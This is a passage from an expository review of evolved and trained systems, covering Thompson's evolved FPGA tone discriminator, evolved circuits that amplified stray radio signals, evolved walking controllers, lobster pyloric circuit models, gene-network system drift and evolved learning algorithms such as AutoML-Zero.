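3. The input goes low and releases the loops in A, which begin to oscillate. The first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation depend on how long the pulse lasted.
4. B and C turn that difference into a 0 or a 1. C then holds this value while the rest of the circuit oscillates.

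Thompson and Layzell understood the fourth step in detail and reproduced it in simulation, but they did not identify what changes in the second step. They ruled out circulating signals, beats between fast oscillations, heat from the circuit's own operation, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 before settling. They guessed that a stray capacitance somewhere in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but had no direct evidence for this.

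The tone discriminator's strategy is known except for how the part that measures the pulse physically stores elapsed time. The particle-only model of the density rules is a more complete explanation because it predicts how often the whole automaton succeeds, whereas no simulation of the whole tone discriminator has told the tones apart.

The analysis did answer one practical question, which was whether the circuit would keep working beyond the five seconds of each fitness test. Even a simple circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour. Thompson and Layzell considered this highly unlikely here, because the high half of every input cycle forces the gates back to the same state, so irregularities can't build up from cycle to cycle. This argument doesn't cover ageing or temperature changes. It also requires the unidentified store to reset with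 each pulse, which seems likely because the circuit can classify pulses just 200 nanoseconds apart.

Another evolved circuit solved a similar timing problem by a different mechanism. Layzell describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. Its output had a period of a quarter of a millisecond, again about five orders of magnitude longer than the delay of a gate. The circuit combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which produced a slow beat as they drifted in and out of step. This mechanism needs constant activity, whereas the tone discriminator measures time while its gates are not switching. The oscillator's mechanism was also easier to find, because analysts can inspect every signal in a simulation.

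### The disconnected cells

The grey cells are the best-known part of the experiment, though accounts of them are usually exaggerated. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *on not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) quotes a version in which five cells had no path to the output, yet disabling any one of them left the chip unable to distinguish the tones.

Thompson found much smaller effects for most of the grey cells. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or slightly delayed the output when the tone changed. One grey cell, at the bottom right, mattered a great deal, but it was not isolated, because two working connections ran through it. It counted as disconnected because its own function output did not connect to anything.

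Thompson at first suggested that the grey cells acted through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling to their immediate neighbours. The later analysis showed that they all lie on or beside the paths that carry signals from part A to parts B and C, where delays are critical. When Thompson and Layzell varied these delays in their simulation, the output suffered in much the same way as when they clamped grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore seem to adjust the timing of nearby signals. How they do so physically is still unclear, but given this role, they are unlikely to be the missing store of elapsed time.

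### Heat and other pieces of silicon

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, describes the circuit as working only at laboratory temperatures. This is roughly true for the two test tones, but the circuit responded gradually to changes in temperature.

During the run, the temperature of the chip's case was about 31°C, give or take five degrees. At 31°C, the finished circuit's output was steady and low for tones below 1.6 kHz, and steady and high for tones above 4.5 kHz. Between those frequencies the output switched back and forth, spending more time high as the frequency rose. The circuit classified pulses longer than about 310 microseconds as long and pulses shorter than about 110 microseconds as short, which left a wide margin for the 500- and 50-microsecond pulses it had to distinguish.

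Heating the chip raised these boundaries and cooling it lowered them. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a nearby 60-watt bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop briefly to 0. With the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the chip cooled to 23.5°C and the 1 kHz tone began to produce brief high pulses. The circuit has no time reference other than its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays all vary with temperature.

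To test whether the circuits depended on particular cells, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Moving the new population back had a similar result, and a different circuit was now the best. The population therefore contained variation that had little effect in one region and a large effect in another. The evolved circuit also performed worse on a second chip of the same model.

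*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) gives independent evidence that evolved circuits can depend on temperature and on the individual chip. It describes oscillators evolved on FPGAs whose frequencies varied with both. The oscillators also ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which the scoring procedure wrongly counted as the target.

Thompson proposed scoring every circuit on about ten chips at once, chosen from different batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly on the others. Thompson expected some circuits evolved this way to generalise, but warned that success was not certain because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

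### Circuits that picked up radio signals

Layzell built the evolvable motherboard partly because FPGAs were hard to probe. It is a grid of electronic switches into which a researcher can plug transistors or other components. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to use it to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors. An engineer would normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but the circuits had no capacitors.

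Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation got nowhere. Layzell therefore gave credit for any output, even noise:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the average strength of the output and f its average frequency, from 20 samples taken over 2 milliseconds, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest rewards a steady signal. If f was 60 Hz or less, only a counted, so a circuit could not score for frequency by picking up hum from the 50 Hz mains supply.

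Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Their mechanism is even less well understood than the tone discriminator's. A typical one did not use beats. Replacing its transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. The researchers suspected that the motherboard's switches were part of the mechanism, but they could probe only the switches' connections, not their internal circuitry.

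Some other circuits earned good scores without being oscillators. An oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The researchers concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling to satisfy the fitness function.

A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. This use was a kind of exaptation, since the tracks were there only to connect components. An open switch served as the input, with a resistance to the signal of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed that the input was sensitive when they noticed that, in many circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell if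 that person was earthed.

The hand test shows that the circuits could respond to electric fields around them, but it doesn't identify the source of the signal. Bird and Layzell report no test in which they switched off the computers or shielded the board, and their wording is cautious. The explanation is plausible, but it has less support than the account of how the tone discriminator's output stage works.

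Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe a single radio circuit that earned a near-perfect score. Bird and Layzell reported only that "some" circuits scored well, and half the runs in their experiment succeeded as intended. Dharna and colleagues also distinguish systems that exploit a badly chosen score from those that exploit a weakness in their environment, and place the radio in the second group. The radio fits both groups, because these circuits needed a nearby source of signals and a score that gave credit for amplified noise.

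Another dependency was easier to test. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope used to observe them, because it had been connecting them to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms. Layzell confirmed this by simulating one of the circuits with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the motherboard's switches in the same order as before. Apparently the circuit depended on some initial condition, such as a charge left by that sequence, and the disturbance to the power supply upset that condition.

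An analyst who ablated only the transistors would miss all these parts. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could never have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences can reach the circuit. They found only one earlier device that had built its own new sensor. In 1958 the cybernetician Gordon Pask passed current through a dish of iron salt solution, which made metal threads grow between the electrodes, and he supplied more current when the threads behaved usefully. In about half a day they grew into a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Harding and Miller later evolved signal filters in liquid crystal, as *Evolution in Materio* recounts, so the approach does not depend on silicon or logic gates.

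### Repeating the work on modern chips

Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments. Manufacturers of later FPGAs kept the format of their configuration files secret, so researchers could no longer tell what changing a particular bit would do. In 2015 engineers published a reverse-engineered description of the format for a cheap chip, the Lattice iCE40.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock. First they designed a simple oscillator by hand, a loop of cells that fire in sequence, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. The oscillator ran at 9.503, 9.912, 9.538 and 9.365 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

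They then evolved an oscillator by counting the pulses it produced in one second and rewarding counts close to a target. The best circuit reached the target, but its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and the measured frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. Even spacing did not improve the score, which depended only on the count.

This evolved oscillator produced no output on two of three other chips. On the third, it ran at about 30 kHz with a completely different waveform. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and the output recovered when the chip cooled. After the chip was refrigerated at 7°C, the circuit produced no output for several minutes, until the chip warmed up.

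The hand-designed oscillator worked on every chip, so clockless circuits can transfer despite ordinary differences between chips. The evolved design was sensitive to those differences. But this was a single, unstable circuit, and Thompson's evolved circuit lost only some of its performance on a second chip, so the experiment can't show how badly evolved circuits usually transfer. The dependence on individual chips also slows the search, because researchers can't simply divide a population among several chips and compare the scores.

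*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (Whitley and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit that performs tone discrimination on the iCE40, although the team was still working on the discriminator when the paper was published. Their set-up could reconfigure the chip over 130 times more often per second than earlier approaches. Because the iCE40 differs in design from Thompson's chip, the result means that the task doesn't need some oddity found only in his.

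The new circuit may or may not use the same strategy. It could measure a pulse by letting something charge slowly while its gates are at rest, or it could keep signals moving and compare their timing. Tests with single pulses and power measurements, like those of 1999, could distinguish these possibilities. If the new circuit is also static during a pulse, comparing the two chips might help identify the physical store.

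In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a newer feature of some Xilinx chips that lets a computer change a cell's function in less than a microsecond. They connected the cells at random, kept the connections fixed, and evolved only the functions. A network of 100 cells learned to recognize handwritten digits from heavily reduced images, at more than three million images per second. Its accuracy was almost 60%, compared with about 87% for a conventional neural network given the same reduced images.

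Another 100-cell network evolved within 250 generations to repeat a stream of bits perfectly with a delay of three places. The network has no conventional storage, so Norman-Tenazas and colleagues attribute its memory to the capacitance and signal delays of the hardware, though they did not separate their effects. Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, so the network had to hold it for only about half a microsecond, roughly a thousandth of the length of the longer pulse in Thompson's task. Signals travelling through a chain or loop of cells might be enough for that, without a slow store like the one in the tone discriminator.

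These networks are also noisy, so the same input does not produce exactly the same internal signals each time. Some of the variation between networks in the final population came from electronic noise rather than differences in their genotypes. The method works on other chips with the same feature, but Norman-Tenazas and colleagues do not report testing an evolved network on a second board.

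## Different dynamics with the same behaviour in walking controllers and gene networks

Researchers can observe every signal in a simulated network, unlike in Thompson's chip, but the network may still be hard to explain if all its neurons change continuously and affect one another, and harder still if every successful run ends with different connection strengths. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999), in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, studied large populations of small evolved networks that made a simulated leg walk, and looked for principles that held despite these differences.

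A *central pattern generator* (CPG) is a circuit of nerve cells that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Animals use such circuits to walk, swim and chew.

### A leg and its neurons

The state yᵢ of each neuron in these networks changes according to

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into an output between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and is negative if the connection is inhibitory. The bias θ determines how readily a neuron becomes active, and the time constant τ determines how slowly its state changes. Neurons can connect to themselves, so a fully connected network of N neurons has N² weights, N biases and N time constants. That makes 15 numbers to evolve for three neurons, 24 for four and 35 for five.

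The body had one leg, controlled by three motor neurons. One raised and lowered the foot, and the other two swung the leg forwards and backwards. When the foot was down, swinging the leg backwards pushed the body forwards. The leg had a limited reach, so the network had to lift the foot, bring it forward and put it down again. Fitness was the average forward speed. Any remaining neurons were *interneurons*, which affected the leg only through other neurons.

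### Neurons that switch each other

Beer and Chiel's group described these circuits using *dynamical modules*. A module is a set of neurons that switch together from one nearly steady state to another while their inputs from the rest of the circuit stay almost constant. During each switch, an analyst can treat the other neurons as fixed and study a few equations instead of all of them.

The simplest module is a single neuron that excites itself. Suppose its connection to itself has weight 8. If the sum of its bias and its input from other neurons is above −2.93, the neuron turns on and its output rises to nearly 1. If the sum is below −5.07, it turns off and its output falls to nearly 0. Between these thresholds, it stays in its previous state.

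Two such neurons can make a rhythm. Give neuron A a bias of −2 and neuron B a bias of −6, let A excite B with weight 4, and let B inhibit A with weight −4. If both start off:

1. A's sum is about −2, which is above the upper threshold, so A turns on.
2. A's output raises B's sum from −6 to about −2, so B turns on.
3. B's output lowers A's sum to about −6, so A turns off.
4. B's sum returns to about −6, so B turns off and the cycle starts again.

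The evolved walkers worked in a similar way. Beer and colleagues broke down the ten best circuits of each size into modules, each with several stable states. They found that each circuit's rhythm was a closed chain in which a change in one module destabilised the next. Many modules were single neurons, some with an identifiable job. The grouping often changed during a step, so neurons that switched together at one point switched separately at another.

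These principles held even though the pattern of connections and the parameter values varied considerably from circuit to circuit. Beer and colleagues attributed this variation to information lost at three stages. Different parameters can produce the same neural dynamics, different dynamics can move the leg in the same way, and different movements can have the same fitness. For example, long slow steps and short quick ones can give the same average speed. Similarly, the foot can only be up or down, so it responds identically to a range of motor signals. The researchers had to analyse the mechanics of the body before they could relate neural activity to walking.

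The chain of modules suggests that two walkers share a strategy when the same modules destabilise each other in the same order. In the two-neuron example, many combinations of weights and biases put each sum on the right side of its threshold and so produce the same four steps. Beer and colleagues listed the possible modular structures, which makes this criterion usable for small circuits. It may not work for larger ones. Circuits with more interneurons walked better, but the researchers saw no compelling reason to expect circuits to keep dividing into functional parts as interneurons are added.

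### Why averaging good circuits can fail

The average of several good controllers may not be a typical good controller, as the two-neuron oscillator shows. Suppose A and B swap roles, so that B now excites A and A inhibits B. The swapped circuit has the same parts and connections as the original, and neuron A produces the same rhythm in both.

| Circuit | Bias of A | Bias of B | Weight, A to B | Weight, B to A | Behaviour |
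|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | −6 | 4 | −4 | Oscillates |
| Roles swapped | −6 | −2 | −4 | 4 | Oscillates |
| Average | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | Each neuron stays on or off |

In the average circuit, the connections between the neurons cancel out and both biases fall between the two thresholds. Neither neuron can switch the other, so the rhythm stops. Crossover between the original and swapped circuits can fail for the same reason. A child with the original's biases and the swapped circuit's connections ends up with neuron A permanently on and neuron B permanently off.

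Relabelling the neurons before averaging would fix this example, but not cases where equivalent circuits differ in more than their labels. The same problem arises in laboratory work, where neuroscientists often average measurements from several animals. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) point out in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* that this treats differences between animals as experimental noise. If each animal has its own working combination of values, the average may describe a circuit that doesn't work.

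### Twenty million lobster circuits

Prinz and colleagues examined how much such combinations can vary in the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating pattern of activity in a small cluster of nerve cells that controls part of a lobster's stomach. A pacemaker fires a burst, then neurons called LP fire, then neurons called PY. They modelled the circuit with one pacemaker, one LP neuron, one PY neuron and seven inhibitory connections, or synapses.

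They simulated every combination of a fixed set of neurons and synapse strengths instead of evolving solutions. The set had five versions each of the pacemaker and the LP neuron, and six of the PY neuron. Four synapses had five possible strengths, and the three leading to PY had six. The strengths ranged from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron. That gives 5⁶ × 6⁴ circuits, or 20,250,000. They then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, with recordings from 99 lobsters.

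| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Right order of bursts | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

All 150 combinations of the three model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm with some set of synapses. As a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues chose one circuit with a medium period and found 633 whose rhythms differed from that circuit's by less than 10% in all 15 features. Within this group, the strengths of most synapses still covered the full range.

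Some parameters did matter. Only 0.1% of the realistic circuits had a synapse from LP to PY stronger than 3 nanosiemens, the third-lowest of its six settings. The pacemaker's own period largely determined the circuit's period. The pacemaker also tended to inhibit LP through a strong fast synapse and PY through a strong slow one, so that LP recovers first and the bursts occur in the right order. In measurements of real animals, the pacemaker inhibits LP and PY in the same way, and the synapse from LP to PY is also weak.

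These circuits therefore have very different parameters but largely share a strategy, in which the pacemaker silences two neurons that then recover in order. The search made a shared strategy likely because every circuit had the same wiring diagram and the researchers had selected LP and PY models that fire when inhibition ends. The result is strong evidence that parameters can vary widely within one strategy, but much weaker evidence about how many strategies could produce the rhythm.

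It also doesn't establish how much real lobsters differ. Prinz and colleagues note that measurements of individual electrical currents in the same identified neuron vary severalfold between animals. But Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, drew on their own experiments and models to question whether nervous systems really use such varied parameters. A real circuit must also work in the presence of different chemicals that alter nerve activity, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that this could rule out many of their solutions. Later simulations added a requirement of this kind, and the surviving circuits still differed widely in some parameters.

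Circuits that produce the same rhythm may also respond similarly to damage. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes tests on 100 parameter sets for a modified pyloric model. As the title indicates, the rhythm was disrupted less by changes to the synapses than by changes to the neurons' own electrical properties.

### Trained networks that switch rhythm

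Gradient descent can also find several solutions to a rhythm task, some of which use different strategies. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 neurons each, starting from different random weights. The neurons were similar to those in the walking controllers, and training adjusted their time constants as well as their connections. A brief input pulse selected one of four rhythms (4–7, 8–13, 14–29 or 30–50 Hz), which the network then had to maintain by itself.

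The loss depended only on how much of the power in the network's average output fell within the chosen frequency band. It placed no direct requirement on individual neurons. All 20 networks learned the task, but they used two different methods to switch from the 8–13 Hz rhythm to the 14–29 Hz rhythm:

- In seven networks, the individual neurons mostly stopped oscillating at 8–13 Hz.
- In the other 13, they kept oscillating at 8–13 Hz, but out of step with one another, so these oscillations cancelled in the average.

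In one network of the cancelling type, the slower oscillation nearly doubled in average strength across the neurons after the switch, but almost disappeared from the output. Someone who recorded only the output would see the same change of rhythm in both groups. The researchers chose the threshold that separated the groups, but the measurements fell into two clusters, so the division probably reflects a real difference.

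The networks also had other features in common. Fast neurons, those with short time constants, produced the two faster rhythms, while many neurons of all speeds contributed to the slowest. Yamaguti and Nakamura tested this by holding some neurons' outputs at their average values, which stopped their oscillations but kept their steady effect on the others. Doing this to the fastest 10% of neurons reduced the median power of both faster rhythms to zero, whereas doing it to the slowest 10% left the median network with 96% of its power at 30–50 Hz and 79% at 14–29 Hz.

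A similar test could confirm the cancelling mechanism. If a network relies on cancellation, silencing a random part of it during the faster rhythm should upset the balance and let the slower rhythm back into the output. In the other type of network, little of the slower rhythm would return, because little of it is present to begin with. Yamaguti and Nakamura's silencing tests measured only the power of the rhythm the network was supposed to produce, so they don't show whether the slower rhythm returned.

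### Gene networks with an exact answer

Researchers found these families of solutions by sampling, which can't reveal every member. For linear systems, mathematicians can write down the whole equivalence class. *System drift and speciation* (Schiffman and Ralph, 2021) applies this to networks of genes that raise or lower one another's activity.

In their model, the vector x lists how far the concentration of each gene's product is from its starting level. The vector u is the input from the environment, and y is the output that natural selection acts on:

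x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

The matrix A describes how the genes affect one another, B how the input affects them, and C how they contribute to the output. A brief unit pulse of input produces the output h(t) = Ce^(At)B. Any other input can be treated as a series of pulses of different sizes, and the network's responses to them add up. Two networks with the same h therefore give the same output for every input.

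Any invertible matrix V gives an equivalent network with concentrations Vx and matrices VAV⁻¹, VB and CV⁻¹. Its output is the same because each V cancels a V⁻¹. This could be just another way of describing the original network, but if each variable has to be the concentration of a particular gene product, the new matrices describe different physical interactions.

For example, suppose two genes don't affect each other. Their products decay at rates 1 and 2, both respond equally to the input, and the output is their sum. In matrix form, A = diag(−1, −2), B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 1). Choosing V = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row, replaces the first concentration with the sum of the two and gives A = [[−1, −1], [0, −2]], B = (2, 1) and C = (1, 0).

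| | Original network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | x₁′ = −x₁ + u | x₁′ = −x₁ − x₂ + 2u |
| Gene 2 | x₂′ = −2x₂ + u | x₂′ = −2x₂ + u |
| Output | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ |
| Response to a pulse | e^(−t) + e^(−2t) | e^(−t) + e^(−2t) |
| Response without gene 1 | e^(−2t) | 0 |
| Response without gene 2 | e^(−t) | 2e^(−t) |

Both networks have the same *transfer function*, (2s + 3)/((s + 1)(s + 2)), which is the factor by which the network multiplies an input of the form e^(st). In the new network, gene 2 no longer contributes directly to the output and only represses gene 1. Removing gene 2 therefore lowers the output of the original network but usually raises that of the new one, so ablation distinguishes two networks with the same behaviour, as it did with the two exclusive-or circuits.

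### Why a change of coordinates is enough

A network is *minimal* if no network with fewer genes has the same behaviour. Any two minimal networks with the same behaviour differ only by some V. The proof uses two properties of minimal networks. Inputs can drive the network into any state, and any two different states eventually lead to different outputs if the network receives the same input from then on. A network that lacked either property could be reduced to one with fewer genes and the same behaviour.

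The proof matches the states of the two networks:

1. Choose a state of one network and a history of inputs that produces it. Give the same history to the other network, and pair the chosen state with the state that the other network reaches.
2. A different history might also have produced the chosen state. The first network's future outputs would then be the same after either history. The second network behaves identically, so its future outputs would be the same too. Since it is minimal, both histories must have put it in the same state, and the pairing doesn't depend on which history we choose.
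3. The same argument works with the networks exchanged, so each state of one has exactly one partner in the other.
4. If we add two input histories together, the resulting states also add, in both networks. Multiplying a history by a number multiplies the state by that number. A pairing that respects both operations must be a matrix, and this matrix is V.

A state here is in effect a group of pasts that lead to the same future, much like the causal states used to analyse cellular automata. Some properties are the same in every minimal version of a network, including the eigenvalues of A (−1 and −2 in the example), which set its rates of growth, decay and oscillation. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) later adapted this approach to compare trained language models.

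Larger networks can contain parts that the input can't affect or that never influence the output. A procedure called the *Kalman decomposition* separates these parts from the minimal network that determines the behaviour. Evolution can change many details of the extra parts without changing the behaviour, as it could with the unused gates in the circuits discussed earlier.

Even a minimal network of n genes usually has n² independent directions in which it can change without affecting its output. If the input and output connections are fixed, a network with m inputs and ℓ outputs still has (n − m)(n − ℓ) such directions, assuming none of these connections is redundant. Schiffman and Ralph give a lower figure, n(n − ℓ − m), but this formula gives zero for their two-gene oscillator, which they show has one such direction.

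### Drift and failed hybrids

Closely related species also often have similar body plans but different gene networks controlling them, according to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020). *Developmental system drift*, or system drift for short, produces these differences. Selection preserves the outcome while mutations gradually change the mechanism, so the population moves through a set of equivalent genotypes, like the neutral networks described earlier. Two separated populations can therefore end up with different mechanisms for the same trait.

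Their offspring may inherit a mixture that doesn't work. Schiffman and Ralph illustrate this with two versions of a gene oscillator. In both, the input affects the two genes equally and only gene 1 contributes to the output.

| Effect | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 on itself | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gene 2 on gene 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gene 1 on gene 2 | −1 | 5 | 2 |
| Gene 2 on itself | 0 | −2 | −1 |
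| Response to a pulse | sin t + cos t | sin t + cos t | e^t |

Gene 2 activates gene 1 in one parent and represses it in the other. In the model, a first-generation hybrid has one copy of each gene from each parent, and its coefficients are the average of theirs. The two effects of gene 2 on gene 1 then cancel, so gene 1 amplifies itself without limit and the hybrid doesn't oscillate, even though both parents oscillate perfectly.

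Schiffman and Ralph acknowledge that these parents differ more than recently separated populations probably would. They also simulated parents whose coefficients differed by about 0.5%, 5% and 25%. For small differences, the error in a first-generation hybrid is proportional to the square of the difference, because equivalent networks form a curved surface and the midpoint between two nearby points lies only slightly off that surface. Second-generation offspring can inherit some coefficients from one grandparent and some from another, which can put them much further from the surface. Their error is proportional to the difference itself. If the populations differed by a tenth as much, the error would be about a hundred times smaller in the first generation but only ten times smaller in the second.

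The two parents in the table also show that evolution can't always get from one equivalent system to another through small neutral changes. The matrix V = [[1, 0], [2, −1]] turns one parent into the other and has determinant −1, while the identity matrix, which changes nothing, has determinant 1. A series of small neutral changes would have to pass through determinant 0, where V is not invertible, so a two-gene population can't drift from one version to the other. Adding a third gene that affects nothing makes this drift possible, because reversing the sign of its variable brings the total determinant back to 1. Unused gates helped the logic circuits in a similar way.

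How often drift creates new species is less certain. Schiffman and Ralph estimate that serious incompatibility could build up in a number of generations comparable to the effective population size, and faster if the population is genetically diverse. Khatri and Goldstein (2019), in *Biophysics and population size constrains speciation in an evolutionary model*, used a more physical model of how molecules interact and also found that incompatibility appeared sooner in small populations. But earlier simulations of purely neutral drift gave mixed results, and Schiffman and Ralph report that most pairs of populations in laboratory drift experiments did not become reproductively isolated.

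There is better evidence that gene networks can change internally while their behaviour stays the same. *Environment-dependent epistasis increases phenotypic diversity in gene regulatory networks* describes experiments that confirmed this process, called system drift, in artificial gene networks. The hidden differences between the networks also helped new patterns of activity appear after further mutation or recombination.

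### What changes in a nonlinear network

Real genes don't respond linearly, and even a simple limit on concentration breaks the equivalence. Suppose no concentration in the earlier two-gene example can rise more than 1.5 above its starting level. A unit pulse raises both genes in the original network to 1, for a total output of 2. In the new network it would have to raise gene 1 to 2, so the limit cuts the output to 1.5. The two networks still behave identically for small inputs, but not for all inputs.

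Neural networks have a related problem. In the walking controllers, each neuron's output is a function σ of its own state. A general V would mix the neurons' states, so σ would have to act on combinations of them. The resulting equations may describe the same behaviour, but not a network of ordinary neurons. In general, the only linear changes that keep the network in its usual form are relabelling neurons and reversing the signs of their states, with matching changes to the weights and biases, so the theorem's n² directions of change are no longer available.

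Yet the walking controllers and model lobster circuits varied a great deal. This was possible because they had to meet a looser standard than the theorem's. A walker only had to produce one good rhythm, and a lobster circuit only had to match 15 features within certain ranges. Neither had to respond to every possible input exactly as another network would. Many more networks meet the looser standard, but there may be no V between them and no formula that lists them all.

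Schiffman and Ralph expect their main conclusions to carry over to nonlinear systems, because a linear system can approximate most nonlinear systems near a given state, and because moderately complex biological models often have parameters that can change without affecting the output. This is a reasonable argument that neutral directions exist near a working solution. But a linear approximation can't describe a dynamical module, since a linear network can't switch between two separate stable states under the same input. Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks show a similar limitation. In one they examined closely, the linear approximation near one state oscillated at 27.7 Hz and the approximation near another at 34.4 Hz. Each was close to the rhythm the network produced from that state, but neither could account for both rhythms.

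## Learning rules and programs found by evolutionary search

The searches described so far produced bit tables, wiring and lists of weights, which are hard to interpret. A search can also evolve computer code. Every line of code has a definite meaning, and the winning program may fit on half a page, so an analyst can read its steps directly and start by asking why they work.

An older experiment shows how hard it can be to understand a learning mechanism inside a network. Baxter (2025), in *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, evolved tiny networks that learn from examples. The text first appeared in a 1992 book, *Complex Systems*, and was posted online in December 2025.

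Each node and each connection weight in these networks is either +1 or −1. The weights that can change all follow one evolved rule, which depends only on the two nodes a weight connects. During training, the environment holds the input and output nodes at the desired values. It then releases the output nodes to test whether the network reproduces the desired output. The task was to learn any of the four true-or-false functions of one input. Four of five runs produced perfect learners, and all five evolved Hebb's rule, under which a weight becomes +1 if its two nodes agree and −1 if they differ.

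One successful network had five nodes and two changeable weights, so it had only 2⁷ = 128 states, and Baxter traced where each one led. For either input, every state settles into one of four stable states, one for each function, and training moves the network into the right one. When a network that has learned "always +1" receives a different input, one of the changeable weights changes, so the weights don't each store the answer for one input. A network that has learned "always −1" uses the same two settings with the inputs swapped. The weights alone are therefore not enough to tell what a network has learned. Baxter found no division into parts with separate jobs.

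### Learning algorithms built from arithmetic

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms written as programs. In each program, a Setup part prepares the memory, a Predict part reads an example and gives an answer, and a Learn part reads the correct answer and adjusts the memory. The 65 available instructions are operations typically taught by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number, and include no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. The search repeatedly picks ten programs at random, adds a mutated copy of the best one, and discards the oldest program in the population.

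In one experiment, a neural network called the "teacher" supplied the correct answers. With a single teacher, the winning program had that teacher's weights written into it. With 100 teachers, a program had to learn, and the search produced a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradient by working backwards from its error. Real and colleagues had made this easier by allowing only the instructions that such a network needs.

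The code is short enough to check by hand, and it differs slightly from the textbook method. The changes to the first layer follow the gradient exactly. In the second layer, the textbook method makes each change proportional to the error times the corresponding neuron's output, but the evolved program replaces the output of any active neuron with 1. The changes still have the right sign because an active neuron's output is always positive.

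A later search started from empty programs, allowed many more instructions and used small photographs. Its best program classified pairs of image types with 84.06% accuracy, against 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The program uses a form of weight averaging, a known technique, but a reader can see this only by knowing how the experimenters call its two parts, Predict and Learn. At the end of Predict, the program replaces the current weights with the sum of all the weights it has had during training, and at the start of Learn it puts the current ones back. During training the two parts alternate, so the swap has no effect. During testing only Predict runs, so the summed weights stay in place.

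### Recognising duplicate programs

Many mutations produce a program that behaves like an earlier one. To avoid fully scoring these programs, Real and colleagues ran each new program for ten training steps and ten test steps on a fixed set of examples. They rounded its predictions and condensed them into a short code, or *hash*. If the hash matched an earlier program's, they gave the new program the earlier program's score. This made the search about four times faster.

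The method treats programs as equivalent if their outputs match on a very small set of inputs. A program that lowers its learning rate after a thousand steps could share a hash with one that never does, and would then receive the wrong score. That risk is acceptable in a search, which can tolerate losing some good candidates, but matching outputs on so few inputs would be weak evidence that two finished programs are equivalent.

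To interpret the winners, Real and colleagues first removed redundant instructions automatically and then looked for pieces of code that recurred in separate runs. They tested these by deleting them, and by inserting them into simpler programs to see whether they helped there too. They also changed the task to see which pieces appeared:

| Change to the task | Recurring piece of code | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
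|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Random noise added inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the data instead of 100 | A learning rate that falls over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Ten image classes instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two have familiar explanations. Noise discourages a network from memorising a small data set, and a falling learning rate helps a short run to settle. Real and colleagues wrote that they did not know the reason for the third, although they could read the code and had shown that the preference was not due to chance.

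### The search that found Lion

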